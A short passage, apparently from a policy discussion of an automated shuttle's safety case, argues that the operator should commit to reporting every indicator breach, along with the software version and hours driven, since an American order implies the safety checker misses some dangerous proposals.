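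The American order would not require the shuttle's operator to report five dangerous proposals in a quarter if the checker had caught them all. The operator should therefore commit in the safety case to reporting every breach of an indicator to the authority, along with the software version and the hours driven.
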